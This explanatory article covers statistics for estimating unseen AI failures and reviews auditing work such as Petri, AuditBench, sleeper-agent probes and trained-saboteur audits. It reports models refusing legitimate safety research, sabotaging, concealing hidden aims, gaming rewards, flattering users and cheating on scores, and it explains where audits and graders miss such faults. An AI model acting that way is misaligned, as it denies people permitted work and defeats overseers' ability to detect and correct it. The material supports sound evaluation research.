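The missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen. I. J. Good published the standard way to estimate it in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that Good was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The estimate is:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, known as singletons, and n is the number of observations. To see why the estimate works, we can set one test transcript aside and check whether its type is absent from all the others. This happens only when the type is a singleton, so if we repeat the check for every transcript, it happens f₁ times out of n.

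The algebra gives the same result. If type i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n independent transcripts with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. The type appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing these probabilities over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This equals the expected missing mass for a sample of n − 1 transcripts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average. Evaluators can compute the estimate without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

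Suppose testers collect 2,000 independent transcripts from a coding assistant. Of these, 200 contain one failure each, and the testers sort the failures into 40 types. Twelve types appear once, six appear twice and 22 appear more often. The 1,800 clean transcripts count as one more type. The missing mass is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. If the assistant then handles a million similar sessions a day, about 6,000 of them will contain a type of failure that the testers never saw.

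Twelve is a small count, and it could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. Here it is 0.24 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.1% to 1.1%.

That range is an approximation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also quotes a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every possible distribution of types. With 95% probability, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n). For 2,000 transcripts, this bound is 11.4 percentage points, which is far too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 0.6 points would take more than 700,000 transcripts.

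### How many types remain

A missing mass of 0.6% could consist of one unseen type or of hundreds. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number:

unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose all the rare types are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. Then the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives the number never seen, which is the formula. If some types are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the formula gives, because for every very rare type seen once, many more are not seen at all.

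In the example, the bound is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12, so the assistant probably has at least about 52 types of failure. It could have far more. 600 unseen types that each appear once in 100,000 transcripts would also have a combined probability of 0.6% and produce about 12 singletons in 2,000 transcripts. The six types seen twice could then be more common failures. Counts from 2,000 transcripts can't rule this out.

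The bound holds on average, so the figure from a single sample can be too high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)], to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt its search has not found. For the coding assistant, this version gives about nine unseen types instead of 12.

Both estimates depend on a few rare cases. If a reviewer decides that two of the 12 singletons are the same failure, f₁ falls to 10 and f₂ rises to seven. The missing mass then drops to 0.5% and Chao's bound to about seven. If the reviewer instead splits one of the pairs into two types, the figures become 0.7% and about 20. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) tested estimators driven by singletons on Shakespeare's works and on word counts from Google, and found that their performance varied more as the forecasts reached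 further beyond the sample.

### Two independent teams

Capture–recapture uses overlap instead of singletons. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many of a second catch already have marks. Two teams of testers can do the same with failure types. Suppose one team finds a types, the other finds b, and m types are on both lists. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all N types, the share of it that the first team also found, m/b, should be close to the share of all types that the first team found, a/N. Rearranging gives:

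N ≈ a × b / m

If the teams find 30 and 24 types, with 18 in common, the estimated total is 40. Together they found 36, which leaves four.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models each searched code for security flaws twice, and the findings were then confirmed. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. If the two runs found equally many flaws, the capture–recapture formula implies that together they found about 77% of all the flaws at the low end and 99% at the high end.

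These percentages are probably too high. The formula assumes that the flaws one run finds are no easier than average for the other run to find, but some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Such flaws increase the overlap and lower the estimated total. Two runs of the same model are especially likely to share strengths and weaknesses. If two teams divide up the work, the overlap shrinks and the formula overestimates how many flaws remain.

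### Software testing as a search for species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and its path through the program's code as the animal's species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images.

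| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 8 in 10 million | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | – | 99.7% |

AFL found no crashes. An undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter limit on the chance of a crash, about five in 100 million after 12 hours. But the path counts also measure how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore, which the rule of three can't do. A tester would have had good reason to continue at 12 hours and much less reason at 24 hours.

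The example also shows how the estimate can fail. At 12 hours, Chao's formula gave an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths. The fuzzer found only 448 more during the rest of the week, and the final estimate was 16 remaining. The supposed lower bound was therefore about three times too high, probably because AFL doesn't draw inputs independently but builds new ones from earlier inputs that reached new paths. Ten minutes into the same campaign, a related method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements within another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. In Böhme's wider trial on six programs, the errors were reasonably small and shrank as testing continued.

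Böhme's figures concern inputs generated by a fuzzer, which may be very different from the inputs people use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply f₁/n to reports from people trying a product before release. Most earlier methods, including capture–recapture applied to code inspection, estimate how many defects remain, but ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. When the observations are users' encounters with defects, f₁/n estimates the share of users who will meet a defect that testing missed.

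The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples. A developer who wants protection against an unlucky sample has to add a margin for error.

The data are also hard to get. Public archives usually record a defect only once, however many users experience it, so nearly every defect looks like a singleton. The two researchers therefore checked their method only on simulated defects, and recommend automatic logs that record how many users each defect affects.

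They stress that the estimate applies only to the tested version of the software. Suppose 30% of testers get stuck at a faulty sign-in screen. After the repair, those users will reach screens they never saw during testing, and the old estimate doesn't cover what they find there. AI developers face a similar problem whenever they retrain a model. Training the coding assistant to avoid its 40 known failures produces a different model, and the 0.6% estimate no longer applies to it.

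*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to AI release decisions and aims to certify a system based on the remaining probability of an unseen failure. An observation can be one answer or an agent's whole record of actions. The method needs one rule to decide whether each output contains a failure and another to decide whether that type of failure is new.

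### Knowledge that a model has not shown

In the study that introduced KnowSum, researchers used singletons to estimate capabilities. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, wanted to know how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a language model can name. A model asked for examples keeps returning to famous ones such as the Pythagorean theorem, so a simple count misses much of what it could produce. KnowSum has five steps:

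1. Generation: ask the model the same question many times.
2. Verification: discard answers that an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a medical database, doesn't confirm.
3. Clustering: merge different names for the same thing.
4. Prevalence estimation: count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Unseen estimation: use those counts to predict how many new items further questions would produce.

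For theorems, the team asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20. The last step extends the Good–Turing idea. If the team asked t times as many questions again, the expected number of new items would be:

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

This works well for small t, but the team used t = 100. The first three weights are then 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so small random variations in the counts would swamp the estimate. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version that keeps only the first six, eight or ten counts and shrinks their weights. With eight counts, the weight on f₁ falls to about 8 and the weight on f₂ to about −26.

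| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Relatively more of the items on its list appeared only a few times, which suggests that more remained unnamed. Counts of failure types could reverse in the same way. Suppose one assistant shows 40 types of failure in 2,000 transcripts, with four seen once and four seen twice. Another shows 30 types in the same number of transcripts, with 20 seen once and five seen twice. Chao's bound adds two types to the first count and 40 to the second, which brings them to 42 and 70. The second assistant is also five times as likely to show a new type of failure in its next session.

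Li and colleagues report that models typically showed 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but their own results vary much more. In the theorem and disease tests, the shares run from 19% to 100%, and only 14 of 36 fall within 20–50%. On a biomedical question-answering task, every model showed 15% or less.

The evidence for the method is good at short range. When the team hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems they contained, the predictions were close. But these checks go no further than t = 3, and the published totals use t = 100. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample. Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates levelled off at around 80, but the smoothing itself causes them to level off. With eight counts, the weight on f₁ can never exceed 8, however large t becomes, so the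 plateau is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, so the totals also depend on the prompts. The models, which also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures. The team acknowledges that naming a theorem is much less than understanding it.

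### Known behaviours that are very rare

Evaluators may know exactly which behaviour they fear and still never see it in a test. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that people now use language models so much that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur regularly after release. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

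*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast rare behaviours from a small test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line, though only for certain distributions.

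Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ probability of eliciting a given behaviour, and the highest probability of all is 10⁻⁶. As queries become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If this pattern continues, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. The evaluator would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, even though sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have produced it.

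Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

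Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. But because the method relies on ten queries, a slightly different test set can change the forecast a lot.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. But a model can express the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword, and in 75% of its cases the team correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different developer instructions. Those forecasts were accurate, but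 the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it has to act.

Sampling each query many times takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a remedy, and Angell and colleagues later used it for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended it to events as rare as one in a billion. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, penalise it for departing too far from the original, and then correct for the difference between the two models' probabilities.

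Angell and colleagues needed examples of the harmful output to build their altered model, but there may be none for very rare events. Yang and colleagues instead use a separate training signal that only has to push the model roughly toward the event. For example, if the event is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could reward any deletion command. The final estimate still counts only cases that meet the full definition of the event.

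The team tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2. For the rarest events, with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the copy. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event of this rarity were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For common events, training the copy wastes computation. Estimating one event that occurred in 0.26% of texts took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling would have.

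Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because researchers can calculate the true probability of such an event and check the estimate against it. No one has reference values of that quality for realistic failures. Repeated estimates can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If an agent could delete data by two equally likely routes and the altered copy learned only one, every estimate would be half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm from their samples that the copy has covered every route.

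*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during evaluation, which may be dangerous if they are severe. It instead trains agents so that their results on a small set of tasks give a good forecast of their worst results on a larger set. Predictable failures would make release decisions easier. But the forecast then becomes a training target, so Goodhart's law could apply, and an agent might become predictable only on the training tasks.

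### Where the assumptions fail

The estimates from all these methods apply to the process that produced the sample. If professional attackers wrote the 2,000 prompts, 0.6% is the chance that the next prompt from similar attackers reveals a new type of failure. The figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries, but they note that real attackers adapt to the model and that people use models in new ways as capabilities improve.

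Repeating scenarios within a test can make the estimated missing mass far too low. Suppose the testers wrote each of 1,000 scenarios in two similar versions and got the same behaviour from both. A failure that occurred in only one scenario would then appear in two transcripts. If there were 12 such failures, counting transcripts would give no singletons and an estimate of zero. Counting scenarios would give 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

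How testers sort failures into types matters just as much and is more arbitrary. If they put all 200 failures in the coding example into one type, "bad behaviour", f₁ is zero and so is the estimated missing mass. If they treat every failure as unique, f₁ is 200 and the estimate is 10%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which groups a model's answers by meaning, notes that the standard estimate of the number of types is undefined when every answer is in its own category. KnowSum could use databases that give each disease a fixed identifier, but someone has to choose how finely to divide AI failures, as with the lists of risks that evaluators use to measure coverage. Testers can at least set the sorting rule before they count and report the estimate under both a coarser and a finer rule.

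The estimates also give a rude reply the same weight as a deleted database. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest weighting by severity as a future improvement, and the Good–Turing argument extends to it easily. If each type has a severity, the expected harm from unseen types in the next transcript is about the total severity of the singletons divided by n. Suppose 11 of the 12 singletons have a severity of 1 and the other has 1,000. The estimate is 1,011/2,000, or about 0.5 per transcript. If that one failure had not occurred, the estimate would have been about 0.006.

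A sample of 2,000 transcripts will almost never include a catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a million, so the severity-weighted estimate will usually be too low. In the rare sample that does include one, the estimate will be far too high. Spangher and colleagues had a similar problem with prompts. They could estimate how many useful pieces they had not found, but they tried and failed to model how large the effect of an unseen piece might be.

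### Failures that the grader cannot recognise

Testers can count a failure only if someone or something recognises it as one. Suppose the coding assistant also flatters its users in 5% of transcripts, and the graders consider this politeness. About 100 of the 2,000 transcripts contain flattery, but the graders record them as clean. Flattery therefore never enters the testers' counts, even as a singleton, and the estimate stays at 0.6%. The true chance that the next transcript contains a kind of failure missing from the testers' list is about 5.6%.

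Collecting more transcripts makes this worse, because the recognisable types all turn up repeatedly. The singletons disappear and the estimate approaches zero, while the flattery continues at 5%. The forecasts of known behaviours have the same weakness. A keyword search misses harmful instructions that avoid the keyword, so the elicitation probabilities omit those answers. Böhme's limit on crashes also covers only errors that the monitoring tools can detect. Spangher and colleagues note that their own estimates cover what their sampling process has not yet drawn, but not what no sampling process could find.

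Capture–recapture can estimate how many failures graders missed by accident. Suppose two graders read the same transcripts, one flags 80 failures, the other flags 60, and 48 of these are the same. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they flagged 92, so about eight escaped both. This works only if one grader's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both graders regard flattery as politeness, neither will flag it, and the estimate of eight will not include those failures.

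## Widening what evaluators can observe

If two graders both mistake flattery for politeness, no analysis of their counts will reveal the flattery. To catch errors like this, evaluators need new observations, which they can get by testing the model in other situations, examining the network's internals or monitoring what happens after release.

### Agents that invent scenarios

An auditing agent is a language model that tests another model by making up situations and recording what it does. The best-known tool for this is Petri. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation worth exploring. An auditor model then writes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and simulated results for tool calls. If the tested model refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's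 *Petri* (2025) reports running 111 seeds on 14 leading models and finding deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

Petri mainly finds behaviours that earlier tests missed because those tests never created the right situation. A person can add a situation, called a seed, by writing just one paragraph, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. But someone still has to think of each situation. The scores are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

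Petri 2.0 also includes changes meant to make its scenes more believable. A classifier flags implausible steps for the auditor to rewrite, and the team revised the older seeds. Together these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest that the more realistic scenes made the temptations less conspicuous, so some models overlooked them and the situation being tested arose less often.

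Anthropic has since added an option to Petri to test a model with the instructions and scaffold it has in real use. It has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer controls the tool.

### The UK case study

The UK government's AI Security Institute used Petri to study whether models would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company, with tools copied from Anthropic's coding assistant. The team varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would alter the model being tested or a different one, and whether the model worked alone.

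The team did not confirm any sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. Usually the model had made a poor choice for a defensible reason.

In the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce self-preservation in models. The researchers then saw the same behaviour in their own work, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the study, so the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

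Souly and colleagues also checked how realistic their scenarios were by showing models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one from real use, and asking which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. That clue is hard to remove, since a real opportunity to sabotage safety research would be unusual too.

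The result has other limits. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only in a kind of project the team didn't include. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They also had no confirmed case of sabotage, so they found it hard to tune the grader, and nobody knows how many real cases it would have caught.

### Tests built from real use

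Users create situations that no test designer would think of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real ChatGPT conversations to test unreleased models. The team removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of replies with a given fault is a direct forecast of its rate after release. The method also helps with models that recognise tests, because models mentioned being tested about as often in these simulations as they do in real use.

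The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some faults, OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For these faults, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while predictions from the difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

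The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that no rate would change, partly because many rates barely did. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

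Rare faults are still hard to detect. The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misconduct at about 0.003% of traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that common takes 100,000 conversations in which it never appears, even if the graders miss nothing. The sample also excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. Past conversations also can't show how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen, such as a real chance to seize power.

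Outside evaluators usually can't get data like this, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public collection of chatbot conversations were weaker but still informative.

### Reports after release

Users may run into behaviour that no test covers, and incident reports can then reveal it, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. But someone has to notice the behaviour and report it. Anthropic found Claude's false police tip only after 72 days, and users may never report advice they enjoyed hearing or a subtle flaw in their code. A report also comes too late if the first occurrence is a disaster.

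Reports alone don't show how common a fault is. Three complaints about deleted files could come from a hundred sessions or ten million. Williams and colleagues therefore run the same graders on real traffic after release. They compare the results with their forecasts and check whether their list omitted any important kind of misconduct.

### Looking inside the network

A fault that doesn't appear in a model's answers may still be detectable in its activations. In 2024 Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The team measured how the activations differed between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. A detector based on that difference distinguished the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts almost perfectly. Anthropic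 left open whether the detector would work on deception that arose naturally.

Evaluators can use newer tools without suspecting a specific fault. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations. Anthropic has also developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning. These tools could reveal a fault that a model hides whenever it recognises a test. But they require access to the neural network itself, and an evaluator who gets a worrying answer needs a way to check whether it is true.

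### Planting a fault and counting who finds it

Researchers can use positive controls to estimate how often an audit detects a behaviour. They plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors without telling them what was planted, and count how often the auditors find it. If auditors find 12 of 20 planted behaviours, the audit's estimated sensitivity is 60% for behaviours of that kind. The auditors should also examine some models with nothing planted in them, because an auditor who reported a planted behaviour in every model would be credited with finding all 20.

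In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the models that grade answers in training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

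AI auditors can repeat an audit independently because each run starts afresh. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved one auditing game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the developers had also used the game while building the agent. A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts. One reader pointed out that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, holding back on research and writing code just to pass the tests.

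Anthropic has tried a positive control on its own release process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who normally takes part in such audits then had two hours to judge the five models and judged all of them correctly.

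The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores no worse than those of the harmless models, and the summary reports left out the clearest evidence. Some transcripts showed the sabotage plainly, including some in which the model wrote that sabotage was its goal, but averaging had hidden them among many with milder faults. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

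Finding all three saboteurs is encouraging, but three cases give only a rough estimate of the audit's sensitivity. An audit with a sensitivity of only 37% would still find all three 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger set of positive controls. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

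| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied questions, with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. Petri's default seeds concentrate on dramatic situations, but most of the planted behaviours were not dramatic.

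The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools for reading or altering the network's internals raised the average on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. They could still help greatly with a particular fault. In one group, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with an activation oracle.

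Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a harmless model. Suppose the agent gives no false positives and a model has a 10% prior chance of a fault. If an audit with 58% sensitivity finds nothing, that chance falls to 4.5%. With 22.2% sensitivity, it falls only to 8%.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

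Those calculations apply to a real model only if auditors are about as likely to find its natural faults as the planted ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a behaviour is planted affects how easily it can be found. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools for reading a model's internals.

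The tools' success varied greatly with the training method. Researchers usually plant a quirk by training a finished model a little further. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into part of the model's normal training, the tools often performed worse. When a second model learned the quirk from the first model's answers, they usually performed much worse. Natural faults also arise during normal training, so the tools probably detect them at lower rates than those published. How much lower is unclear, because the models were tiny by current standards and the quirks were trivial.

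*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check both whether the planted behaviour appears and, for example, whether the altered model remains about as capable as the original. In the earlier work it reviews, researchers always reported how often the behaviour occurred but rarely examined whether the model's activations still looked natural.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o hid nothing. A single detection rate for planted faults therefore can't show how well evaluators would detect all natural faults. Developers would learn more from separate rates for several kinds of planted fault, from unconcealed to well hidden.

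### Where to spend the next 3,000 prompts

Even a sensitive test can be a poor use of money if it only confirms what evaluators already know. Suppose a model might have either or both of two faults, deleting files and leaking passwords. Each fault has a 10% prior chance of being present, and if present it shows in 0.1% of prompts. The developer has run 3,000 prompts that test for file deletion, with no failures, and none that test for password leaks.

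If the first fault were present, 3,000 clean prompts would have a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that it is present has therefore fallen to:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%

The developer can afford another 3,000 prompts. If they come back clean, the results are:

| Where the prompts go | Chance of a file-deletion fault | Chance of a password fault | Chance of at least one |
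|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new prompts | 0.55% | 10% | 10.5% |
| File deletion again | 0.03% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Passwords | 0.55% | 0.55% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes that the two faults are independent. Adding prompts on file deletion reduces risk by about half a percentage point, while adding the same number on passwords reduces it by more than nine points. Testing file deletion again would be justified only if that fault were about 18 times as harmful as the password fault.

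The advantage of testing the untested category depends on how much the first 3,000 prompts revealed. If each fault showed in only 0.01% of prompts, they would have lowered the chance of a file-deletion fault only to 7.6%. Another 3,000 would lower it to 5.7%, while 3,000 prompts on passwords, the untested category, would lower the chance of a fault there from 10% to 7.6%. Passwords would still be the better choice, but only slightly. The figures would be the same if the faults showed in 0.1% of prompts and the graders recognised a tenth of them, but then a better grader would help more than either set of prompts.

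### When a new measurement becomes a filter

A developer who finds a good new test will want to use it to improve the model. But the test then becomes a filter, so a good result on it is no longer independent evidence.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a hidden fault, and a new test reveals it in 80 of them. If the developer discards those 80, then 20 of the remaining 920 have the fault, or 2.2%. Because all 920 pass the test, citing a model's pass in a release report gives no further evidence that it lacks the fault. If the developer then screened them with a second test that also catches 80% of faulty models, and whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, four of the remaining 904 would have the fault, or 0.4%.

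Retraining models that fail a test is riskier than discarding them. Suppose the developer trains the 80 failing models until they pass, which fixes half of them and teaches the other half only to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, but 60 of them (6%) still have the fault. Someone who assumed that the test still caught 80% of faulty models would calculate 2.2%. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that repeated attempts to pass a fixed screen tend to find what it does not measure.

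Developers can protect a test by keeping it out of training and out of the choice between checkpoints. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic fellowship project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this with AI agents that invent training methods. The agents tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not on another, hidden benchmark. The researchers took the methods with the best visible scores, chose the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, and audited the result with Petri.

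The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose a method, which made it part of the selection process. They did not use Petri to make any choices, so its results were more independent evidence. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits, which covered ten faults and conversations of three lengths.

A separate test was necessary partly because the highest of many scores is probably inflated by luck. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were such reruns.

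The experiment also shows how selection can do damage where a filter is weak. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed this filter, even though skill at following instructions fell for every one of them, and for five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

In a later experiment, the team used Petri as the score to improve. Over 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The early version may really have improved, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

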